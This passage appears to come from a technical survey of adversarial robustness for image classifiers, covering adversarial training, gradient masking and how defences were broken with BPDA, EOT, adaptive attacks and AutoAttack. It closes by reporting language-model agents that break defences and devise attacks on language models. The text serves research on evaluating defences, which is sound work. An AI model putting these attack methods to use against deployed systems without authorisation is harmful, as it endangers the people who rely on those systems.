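Step 4 treats δ as a constant, although the most harmful change depends on the parameters and will be slightly different after the update. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s gives the justification. Write φ(θ) for the largest loss that any allowed change can produce on one image. If the loss varies smoothly with θ and a single change δ* produces that maximum, then

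gradient of φ at θ = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed

A linear classifier with two weights confirms this. For input (1, 1), label +1 and ε = 0.4, the worst-case margin is w₁ + w₂ − 0.4(|w₁| + |w₂|). At w = (3, −1), its slopes in w₁ and w₂ are 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The most harmful change turns the input into (0.6, 1.4), where the ordinary margin, 0.6w₁ + 1.4w₂, has the same slopes.

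Deep networks violate the theorem's conditions. Their units often replace negative numbers with zero, which puts kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks fill no volume in the space of parameters, so training should never land exactly on one. PGD also finds only a local maximum. They replied that the theorem still applies to the smaller perturbation set in which this local maximum is the highest point, so the update makes progress against that adversarial example. This is weaker than progress against all of S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply and relies on the good results in practice.

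A third problem arises when several changes are equally harmful. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a nonzero gradient at any one maximizer gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) disproved this with a counterexample. Cevher's lecture slides, *Mathematics of Data* (2023), give a very simple one. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximizer. Picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 and an update toward negative θ, but |θ| rises in that direction too. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both.

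Huang and colleagues had proved a more careful version in 2015, showing that the gradient at a maximizer is the correct one almost everywhere, which leaves out the kinks. Training can still be drawn toward a kink, because the minimum of a worst-case loss often lies on one, as it does for |θ|. A corrected method computes many maximizers and looks for a direction that lowers the loss at all of them. But Cevher notes that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter in practice.

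### One hundred thousand restarts

The more serious doubt is whether PGD gets close to the inner maximum. For five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set and ran it until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range, without outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the latter had much lower losses.

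The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly perpendicular to one another. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. Because the loss had many separate peaks of similar height, one PGD run did about as well as thousands. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand every attack that relies only on gradients.

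If more than about 3 in 100,000 random starts led to a much higher peak, the experiment would very probably have found one. The experiment cannot rule out peaks that gradient steps almost never reach, as they acknowledged, and ten images are a small sample. Their own MNIST network, trained with an ℓ∞ limit, later turned out to be a counterexample. Under an ℓ2 limit, PGD failed to fool it even with changes large enough to alter the digit itself, but an attack that uses no gradients did far better. The network's first layer had learned to compare pixel values with fixed thresholds, which probably left PGD without useful gradients.

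### Network size and the first results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels, and 40 PGD steps per training example. The trained network classified 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly. Its accuracy was 93.2% under a single run of 40 PGD steps and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. The last column gives each network's final loss on the examples it was trained on.

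| Training examples | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Unmodified | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| FGSM | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
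| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The best network reached 45.8% robust accuracy, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary network of the same size. Its standard accuracy was about eight points lower. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

Madry et al. concluded that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. A boundary that separates the training images may be fairly simple, but a robust one must also separate the boxes of allowed changes around them, so it has to be more complex. On MNIST, very small networks that could learn the ordinary task failed to learn under PGD training and predicted the same digit for every image.

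Widening the network cut the loss on PGD training examples by a factor of about 50, from 1.11 to 0.0218, but raised robust accuracy on the test images by only 2.1 points. The wide network had nearly solved the min-max problem for its 50,000 training images, so better optimization on the same images could not have closed much of the gap.

### What the optimization no longer guarantees

Adversarial training kept the min-max objective of robust optimization and a separate uncertainty set for each example. It lost the dual bound, which limits the inner maximum of a robust linear program from above and so serves as a proof. PGD approaches the maximum from below:

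L(θ, x + δ found by PGD, y) ≤ max over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y)

Training lowers the left-hand side but does not necessarily lower the right-hand side. For example, the wide network trained on FGSM examples had a training loss of only 0.0056, yet PGD fooled it on practically every test image. A small worst-case loss, the target that Mądry and colleagues set, would guarantee robustness if anyone could compute it, but a small loss under PGD is only evidence that one attack fails.

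Even solving the inner maximization exactly would not guarantee that training converges to a robust classifier. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a game in which the attack and a linear classifier are alternately updated, each to the best response to the other. They proved that this process may never converge, although the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier.

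This can happen with a fragile feature. Suppose an input averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.2. The classifier gives it a positive weight, so the attacker shifts the averages to −0.1 and +0.1. Retrained on the shifted data, the classifier gives the input a negative weight. The attacker then shifts it the other way, retraining restores the positive weight, and the cycle repeats. In practice, adversarial training changes the parameters only slightly between attacks instead of computing a full best reply, so the theorem identifies a risk of the method but doesn't describe every training run.

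### Why one-step training collapses

FGSM examples are a poor substitute for the inner maximum because the network can lower its loss on them without becoming robust. The loss can become so curved around each image that the gradient there points to a harmless corner of the perturbation set. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction is 1 at the original image, 5 after four brightness steps and 0.1 after eight. FGSM with ε = 8 goes directly to the last point, where the loss is 0.1. PGD moves two brightness steps at a time, so it reaches the point where the loss is 5.

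The table above shows that both networks did better on FGSM examples than on unmodified images. This can happen because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change to an image, so the change can carry information about the label. A network trained on enough of these changes can learn to predict the label from them.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called the failure catastrophic overfitting and found that starting each FGSM step at a random point in the perturbation set, instead of at the original image, could prevent it. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with ε = 8/255, tested with 50 PGD steps from ten starting points.

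| Start of the FGSM step | Step size | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

A step of 16/255 moves every pixel value to the edge of its range from any starting point, so the training examples all lie in the corners of the perturbation set again and the collapse returns.

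Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations. If a pixel's perturbation starts at a random value between −8 and +8, moves by 8 and is then clipped to that range, its average size is 6 instead of 8. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over the shorter distance. If this explanation is right, the random start should stop working when ε is large, and the paper reports that it does.

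*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that robustness depends on the ability to recover from collapse. It tested this by training a network with plain FGSM, without a random start, and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while FGSM with a random start but no switch to PGD collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start also only postponed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th.

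The two explanations are compatible, because a shorter step can make collapse rarer and a random start can help training escape it when it happens. Several later remedies address the approximation directly. GradAlign, for example, trains the network to have similar input gradients at the original and perturbed images, which keeps the loss closer to linear between them. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), none of these methods adequately explains how collapse happens.

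### The cost of an update

Researchers are interested in one-step training because PGD requires so much computation. Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the pixels, and the update can begin only after all the attack steps are finished. Wong and colleagues put the slowdown at about N times for N attack steps. An attack step takes a little less computation than an update because it doesn't need the gradient for the parameters, and one 2024 estimate is that an update with ten attack steps takes roughly nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

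Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network took 4,966 minutes (nearly three and a half days) to train, but much of that time had little to do with the attack. Wong and colleagues trained a different network with seven-step PGD in 69 minutes by using techniques from a competition in fast ordinary training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With the same techniques, training took 12 minutes using FGSM with a random start and 21 minutes using "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times and updates both the parameters and the perturbation with each backward pass.

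Wong and colleagues described FGSM with a random start as no less effective than PGD training. Their best FGSM network matched the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but their own accelerated PGD training reached 50.69%. One-step training saves computation and is worth using if someone checks for collapse with a stronger attack, but the extra steps still add some robustness.

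### TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on perturbed images and has no setting for the balance between standard and robust accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a method with such a setting. Laurent El Ghaoui, one of the co-authors, had linked robust linear programming to support vector machines in 2002.

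They started from an exact decomposition:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus standard accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but would get wrong after some allowed change. In the made-up five-image test at the start, the deer is a natural error and the ship and the cat are boundary errors, so the robust error is 1/5 + 2/5 = 3/5.

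TRADES gives each part its own term. For two classes, with labels +1 and −1 and a score f(x) whose sign is the answer, the objective is

minimize over f: E[ ℓ(f(x)·y) + max over δ in S: ℓ(f(x)·f(x + δ)/λ) ]

where ℓ is a smooth, decreasing loss such as log₂(1 + e^(−z)). The first term compares the answer on the unmodified image with the correct label. The second compares the answer on the perturbed image with the answer on the unmodified one, and the label does not appear in it. Minimizing it pushes the decision boundary away from the image even if the classifier has the class wrong.

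The number λ sets the balance between standard accuracy and robustness. Suppose f(x) = 2 and the most harmful change lowers the score to −0.5. With λ = 1, the second term is about 1.89. If training raises the perturbed score to 1.5, the term falls to 0.07, a reduction of 1.82. With λ = 10, the same improvement reduces the term by only 0.27, so training gives more weight to standard accuracy. Zhang and colleagues proved that their objective leads to an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. The bound again requires the true maximum over δ, which training only approximates.

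The TRADES paper reported robust accuracy of about 57%, while no defence in an earlier survey had exceeded about 47% under the same kind of attack. A TRADES entry also won a public competition with about 2,000 submissions in 2018. It is less clear how much of this success comes from the objective itself, since a later comparison on a smaller network, reported below, found TRADES slightly behind plain PGD training.

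### The attacker's objective

Robust accuracy depends on the number of classification errors, but PGD maximizes cross-entropy. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for training the network but not for attacking it. Classification error jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient, so ordinary training minimizes a smooth upper bound on it. If the upper bound is low, the error must be low too. But an attacker can raise the upper bound without causing an error.

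Their example has ten classes. Suppose one allowed change gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The cross-entropy is 2.21, but the answer is still right. Another change gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The answer is wrong, although the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy will choose the first change and miss the adversarial example.

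Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different objectives, which makes the problem a bilevel one:

minimize over θ: E[ cross-entropy(θ, x + δ*, y) ]

where δ* maximizes, over δ in S and over wrong classes j: score of j at x + δ − score of y at x + δ

If the largest difference is positive, x + δ* is an adversarial example; otherwise, the image has none. The attack, called BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class (nine per image on CIFAR-10) and keeps the best result.

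Huang and colleagues faced the same choice in 2015. On an ordinary MNIST network, accuracy fell to 7.4% under an attack aimed at the nearest wrong class and to 20.1% under an attack of the same size designed to raise the loss. They still trained with the second attack, because the first multiplied the computation required by the number of classes.

Robey and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network in several ways and attacked it with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The table gives accuracy at the best point in training, chosen on separate validation images, and at the end.

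| Training method | Standard accuracy, best stage | Accuracy under APGD, best stage | Accuracy under APGD, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96% | 41.56% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With BETA, robust accuracy barely declined after the best stage of training. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in training, comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. At the best stage, ten steps of BETA gave practically the same robust accuracy as ten steps of PGD and 1.7 points higher standard accuracy, but needed nine times as many searches.

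Mądry and colleagues had also attacked their wide CIFAR-10 network by maximizing the difference between wrong and correct class scores. The network kept 46.8% accuracy under that attack, compared with 45.8% under ordinary PGD. The ten-class example proves that the flaw in the attacker's objective can make an attack miss an adversarial example. But on networks trained with PGD, correcting the flaw changes robust accuracy by a few percentage points at most, while robust accuracy is about forty points below standard accuracy.

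## Apparent and real robustness: how defences are tested

A stronger attack usually lowers the measured robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network by a few percentage points. Most other defences have lost far more, and many have lost nearly all their reported robustness.

Standard accuracy is a count of correct answers, but measured robust accuracy also depends on how well an attack searches for harmful changes to an image. If the search finds none, the tester cannot tell whether none exist or the search missed them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender who claims robustness has to show that no attack can succeed, while a single successful attack is enough to refute the claim.

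### Threat models and adaptive attacks

A threat model states the conditions under which a defence should work, including the perturbation set and what the attacker knows, such as the architecture, the parameters and the training data. If the defence makes random choices while classifying, the threat model also states whether the attacker knows those choices or only their probabilities. As an example of a testable claim, Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). They reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

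An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, using everything the threat model lets the attacker know about it. Suppose an inventor puts a noise filter in front of a classifier, computes adversarial examples against the classifier alone, and finds that the filter neutralizes most of them. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows about the filter will attack the filter and the classifier together. If the inventor then changes the filter, the defence must be tested again with a new adaptive attack.

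### A defence that only hides the gradient

The earlier linear classifier with weights (3, −1) correctly gives the input (1, 1) a positive score of 2, but with ε = 0.6 an attacker can move the input to (0.4, 1.6), where the score is −0.4. One possible "defence" is to round the score to the nearest 0.1.

| Input | Score before rounding | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2.0 |
| (1.001, 1) | 2.003 | 2.0 |
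| (1.1, 1) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| (1, 1.1) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| (0.4, 1.6) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. Rounding removes that effect, so the gradient is now zero at almost every input. FGSM and PGD therefore stay where they are, and a tester who relies on them will find no adversarial example. The adversarial example at (0.4, 1.6) still exists, and an attacker can find it by deleting the rounding step, or by changing each input in turn by 0.1 and watching the score. The score rises by 0.3 for the first input and falls by 0.1 for the second, which recovers the slopes 3 and −1. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, use a similar example to show that gradient attacks are not always stronger than attacks that only query the model.

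Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The gradients may be zero, point in an unhelpful direction, or change too quickly to follow.

Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes MNIST networks, trained on several kinds of attack at once, that lowered their training loss partly by masking gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking even in a model with no rounding, compression or other step that obviously breaks the gradient. The literature review in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that TRADES can also mask gradients under some training settings.

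### Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Defensive distillation was an early and influential case. It trains two networks of the same design:

1. Train the first network in the ordinary way, but divide its scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
3. Train the second network to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing its scores by T.
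4. Use the second network without the division.

The softer labels used in distillation were meant to prevent overfitting and so remove the "blind spots" where adversarial examples were thought to lie. In the first tests, distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The last step explains much of this result. Suppose T is 100 and the second network learns to give the correct class a probability of about 0.94. The correct class's score must then exceed each of the other nine by about 5 after the division, or 500 before it. Without the division, each wrong class has a probability of about e^(−500), or roughly 10^(−217), which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also rounds to zero. The network still gives the same answers, because multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change which is highest.

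Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked the scores themselves. In its simplest form, their loss is

highest score of any wrong class − score of the correct class

which is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. Multiplying the scores by 100 makes this loss's gradient 100 times larger but doesn't change its direction. Like the first attack on deep networks in 2013, theirs looks for the smallest successful change. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they reported three versions: one for the ℓ2 norm, one for the ℓ∞ norm and one for the number of altered pixels. All three succeeded on 100% of images, for distilled and ordinary networks alike.

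They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They computed adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these fooled the distilled network too. They therefore proposed that researchers should have to show that any new defence stops such transfer.

Combining several weak defences did not produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of image filters and combinations of detectors, which try to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Adaptive attacks defeated both kinds with small changes to the image, and neither was much harder to fool than its individual parts.

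### Nine defences at one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

The seven defences made the gradient unreliable in three ways. Some used steps with no useful slope, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Some made random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice was wrong for the next. Others passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank toward zero or became extremely large.

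For steps with no useful slope, the authors introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forward to get its answer, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth one when computing the gradient. If a filter g changes images only slightly, the attacker can pretend that it does nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step is then slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still finds an adversarial example. For randomized defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

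| Defence | Images | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |

All four rows use a limit of 0.031. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to make the network less linear, in response to the linear account of adversarial examples. They wrote a special attack for the encoded images and used it for both training and testing, but it was weak. The resulting network was less robust than one with adversarial training and no encoding.

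PixelDefend uses a model of what natural images look like to clean each image before classification. Its inventors dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult and computationally demanding, but BPDA made one practical. Researchers also used EOT to attack random resizing across many of its random choices, which the inventors of that defence had described as computationally impossible.

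Two of the nine defences held up, and both were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network below the claimed level. The other defence had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at a perturbation limit of 0.015.

The paper lists five results that should make a tester suspect gradient masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
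- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger size limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Before anyone broke thermometer encoding, a black-box attack had already been more effective against it than a white-box attack, a sign that the white-box test was too weak. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the original paper's white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have failed to find some adversarial examples.

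### Thirteen defences with adaptive attacks

By 2020, almost every new defence came with an adaptive attack by its inventors, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to see whether this had made claims of robustness reliable. They got around all thirteen using only known techniques. Many inventors had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own.

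The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps the largest few activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Changing the input by less than 0.1% can alter which activations survive and make the loss jump. Its inventors intended these jumps to make the gradient useless to attackers, and claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, so the defence had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

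Another defence gave each class a codeword of ones and zeros and trained a separate network to predict each digit. Its inventors reported 57% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure could not be right, because a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, which holds any classifier to about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The original attacks had missed adversarial examples because the defence used a chain of exponentials and logarithms that cancelled out mathematically but produced large rounding errors in the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the chain, attacked the underlying scores, and reduced accuracy at 0.031 from 57% to less than 5%.

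A third defence was a detector that added random noise to an image and rejected the image if the scores changed too much, since ordinary attacks produce examples that react unusually to noise. Its claimed detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a change that gave the image the same scores as an ordinary image of another class, averaging over the noise as they searched. The detector caught none of the resulting examples.

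They concluded that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and their results are hard to compare when every defence faces a different one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore put together AutoAttack, which runs without any adjustment by the tester. Its four parts are:

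1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
2. **APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.** It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, again for nine wrong classes.
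4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The DLR loss deals with the weakness that distillation had exploited. In its basic form it is

−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose the correct class has a score of 8 and the next two classes have 5 and 2. The loss is −3/6, or −0.5. If a defence multiplies all the scores by 100, the loss is −300/600, which is still −0.5. The Carlini–Wagner loss would change from −3 to −300, so very extreme rescaling could still cause numerical problems for it.

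Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. They also tested nine cases with random components, averaging the gradient over 20 runs, and found drops of more than 10 points in seven.

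The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each part of AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 or 0.031. Zhang and Xu's network, published in 2020, had the highest reported robust accuracy of those tested at this limit.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
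| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The two networks with well-tested forms of adversarial training lost about three points each. Zhang and Xu's network fell from first place to below the much older network of Mądry and colleagues. Under the cross-entropy attack alone, it would still have seemed far more robust than Mądry's. Against k-Winners-Take-All, FAB failed on every image the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, did best. A tester who used only one of these attacks could have misjudged either defence.

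### RobustBench and the limits of a fixed test

RobustBench, which Bunzel calls the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The model makes no random choices when it classifies an image. A random model can give different answers to the same image, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
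- The model doesn't run an optimization of its own for each image, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or expensive.

Defences that break these rules and have no proof of robustness often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules could also exclude a defence that works, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. Entrants must publish a paper and share the trained model, and the maintainers run the test themselves.

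A fixed test loses some of its value once everyone knows it. A researcher who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may, without intending to cheat, choose one that resists only AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues therefore invite others to attack the listed models, and they publish the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient attacks have run.

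They added the warning because of the k-Winners-Take-All defence. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced the defended network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to the defence reduced a similar network's accuracy to almost zero. AutoAttack had shown that the defence's claimed robustness was false, but it still overestimated how robust the network was.

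For adversarially trained networks, the remaining error in measured robustness seems much smaller. Researchers had tried out new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network for years, yet the two strongest differed by only 0.03 points. The leading model in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest attack then known. These small differences don't prove that the error is small, since similar attacks can miss the same adversarial examples. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

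### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed not to need adversarial training. "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and classifies them together. It also uses a rule called CrossMax to combine predictions from several layers of the network while limiting the influence of any one layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Strong attacks also produced changes that looked like the target class, as researchers had previously seen in robust networks.

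In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its inventors' code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each of the last three rows adds something to the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
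| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Take more steps, average more often and use a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax and the random noise had masked the gradient. RobustBench would have excluded the defence because of the random noise, but the defence's inventors had relied on AutoAttack as evidence. An existing check would have given them reason to doubt this evidence. It replaces a network's last layer with one that guarantees an adversarial example near every image, then runs the original attack to see if it can find them. Here the attack found them only 60% of the time.

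Attacks can have faults too. Fort discovered that a programming error in the first version of the re-evaluation let the attack change images by up to ten times the size limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the results and now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. The corrected attack still removed most of the claimed robustness.

### Diffusion-based purification

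Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise from images. A purification defence adds noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise over many steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise should drown out the adversarial perturbation.

Such defences are hard to test because they combine randomness with a long computation. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against them to this randomness, to vanishing or exploding gradients, and to the memory needed to store every step of the computation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with averaged gradients succeeds more often than AutoAttack.

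BPDA's usual shortcut, treating the filter as if it did nothing, also works poorly against diffusion purifiers because they change even unaltered images considerably. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression barely change unaltered images, so the shortcut is a fair approximation for them.

The measured robustness of DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, has fallen as attacks improved. Its inventors reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022, and a better test in 2023 gave 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient through every denoising step, recalculating intermediate results to save memory, and averaged it over many random runs, which lowered the figure to 45.83%. According to Talluri, work from 2025 found that the robustness of such defences collapses once the attacker computes gradients correctly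 and samples enough of the randomness, even if the defence takes a majority vote over several runs.

### Agents that test defences

Most techniques that break new defences are now standard, and the slow part is applying them to someone else's code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this. They searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code, but could run only those from 46 papers, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a course on evaluating robustness.

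The agent had to run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM and then use a many-step attack. An attack counted as a success if it cut accuracy to less than half the standard accuracy. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent ran 31 of the 51 real defences, made 22 differentiable, got FGSM to work on 13 and broke 11, or about 21% of the total. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

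These scores date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to current agents, which are much better at working with unfamiliar code. *Claudini* (2026) describes a Claude-based research agent that devised attacks on language models. The attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining their ideas. The paper proposes attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence. Unlike AutoAttack, agents can adapt an attack to each defence, so the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated no longer holds in general. A defence may still be weak even if an agent fails to break it.

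### How much progress the failed defences cost

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that later tests showed to be ineffective. The effort spent on these defences, and on work that built on them, could have gone into better methods. But this lost effort probably explains only a small part of the slow rise in robust accuracy.

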